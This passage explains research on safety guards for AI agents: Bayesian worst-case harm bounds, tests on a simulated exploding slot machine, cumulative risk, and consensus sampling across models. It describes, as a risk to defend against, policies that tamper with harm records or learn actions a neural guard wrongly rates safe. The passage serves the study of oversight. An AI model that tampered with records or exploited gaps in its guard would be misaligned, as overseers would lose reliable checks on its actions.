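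$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*, D) \;\leq\; \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}^\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, D)$$

at all times with probability at least $1 - \delta$, as long as $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior weight.

Suppose three theories have weights of 60%, 39% and 1%, and the chance of harm from some action is 0.1%, 2% and 90% under them, respectively. The weighted average is about 1.7%, so a guard that compares the average with a 5% limit would allow the action. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 or less, the set includes the third theory, so the worst case is 90% and a guard that uses the worst case would block the action.

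Bengio and colleagues tested such guards on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a payout is too high, so the agent's reward conflicts with safety. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guard blocked almost everything, and the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like the guard that averages, sometimes better and sometimes worse. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, which is near the end of the range where the agent could hardly act. The experiment supports the theory but doesn't show that the bound is useful at the settings where it holds.

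Limiting the risk of each action separately can also let the total risk build up. Even a guard that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

Designers can use the guard without knowing the policy's goal, which doesn't appear in the bound, but they do need to know what they want to avoid. The bound requires harm to be a yes-or-no variable that each theory can predict. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers needn't write a formal safety rule. They could supply data about which outcomes were harmful, or a description in words, and different theories can then reflect different interpretations of it. Somebody still has to decide what the data or the description should cover. If harm in the coin game means falling into a pit, a policy that runs safely past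 the coin passes every check. To stop it, the designers would have to count missing the coin as harm, which requires knowing that the coin matters.

The policy might also try to tamper with the records of harm. As in the example of the operator's keyboard, the guard can block the first attempt if its set of theories includes one that predicts harm itself, not just the record of it, and counts tampering as harmful. Bengio and colleagues leave a harder problem open. A real guard would estimate risk with a neural network, and a policy could learn to find actions that the network wrongly rates as safe.

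### When nobody knows which source to trust

Imitation, quantilisation and asking for help all depend on a trustworthy source. Cohen and colleagues require only that the demonstrator avoid the particular outcomes the designers fear, not that it be good in every way. But if the demonstrator is a network with a misgeneralised goal, a perfect imitation reproduces that goal.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) weakens this requirement. It assumes that some models in a group are safe, but not that anyone knows which ones. Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.9, and two safe ones give it 0.001 and 0. Averaging the three gives the answer a probability of about 0.3, while taking the median gives 0.001. Taking the minimum would be safer still, but an unsafe model could then block every useful answer by giving it zero probability.

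Kalai and colleagues use the median only as motivation. Their algorithm either answers or abstains, and its risk is competitive with that of the safest models in the group. It needs only to sample from the models and compute the probabilities of their outputs, so nobody has to understand how they work. This could catch harmful outputs that no filter would recognise. However, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that the method isn't robust or practical enough to deploy, and proposes a variant with its own proven limit on risk for groups in which safe models outnumber unsafe ones.

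The safe models also have to overlap, because otherwise the system abstains too often. But models with similar training can overlap because they share a mistake, so overlap is reassuring only if it comes from the models being safe. Three policies trained on the original coin levels would probably agree almost perfectly about running to the wall, so the system would run past the coin and never abstain.
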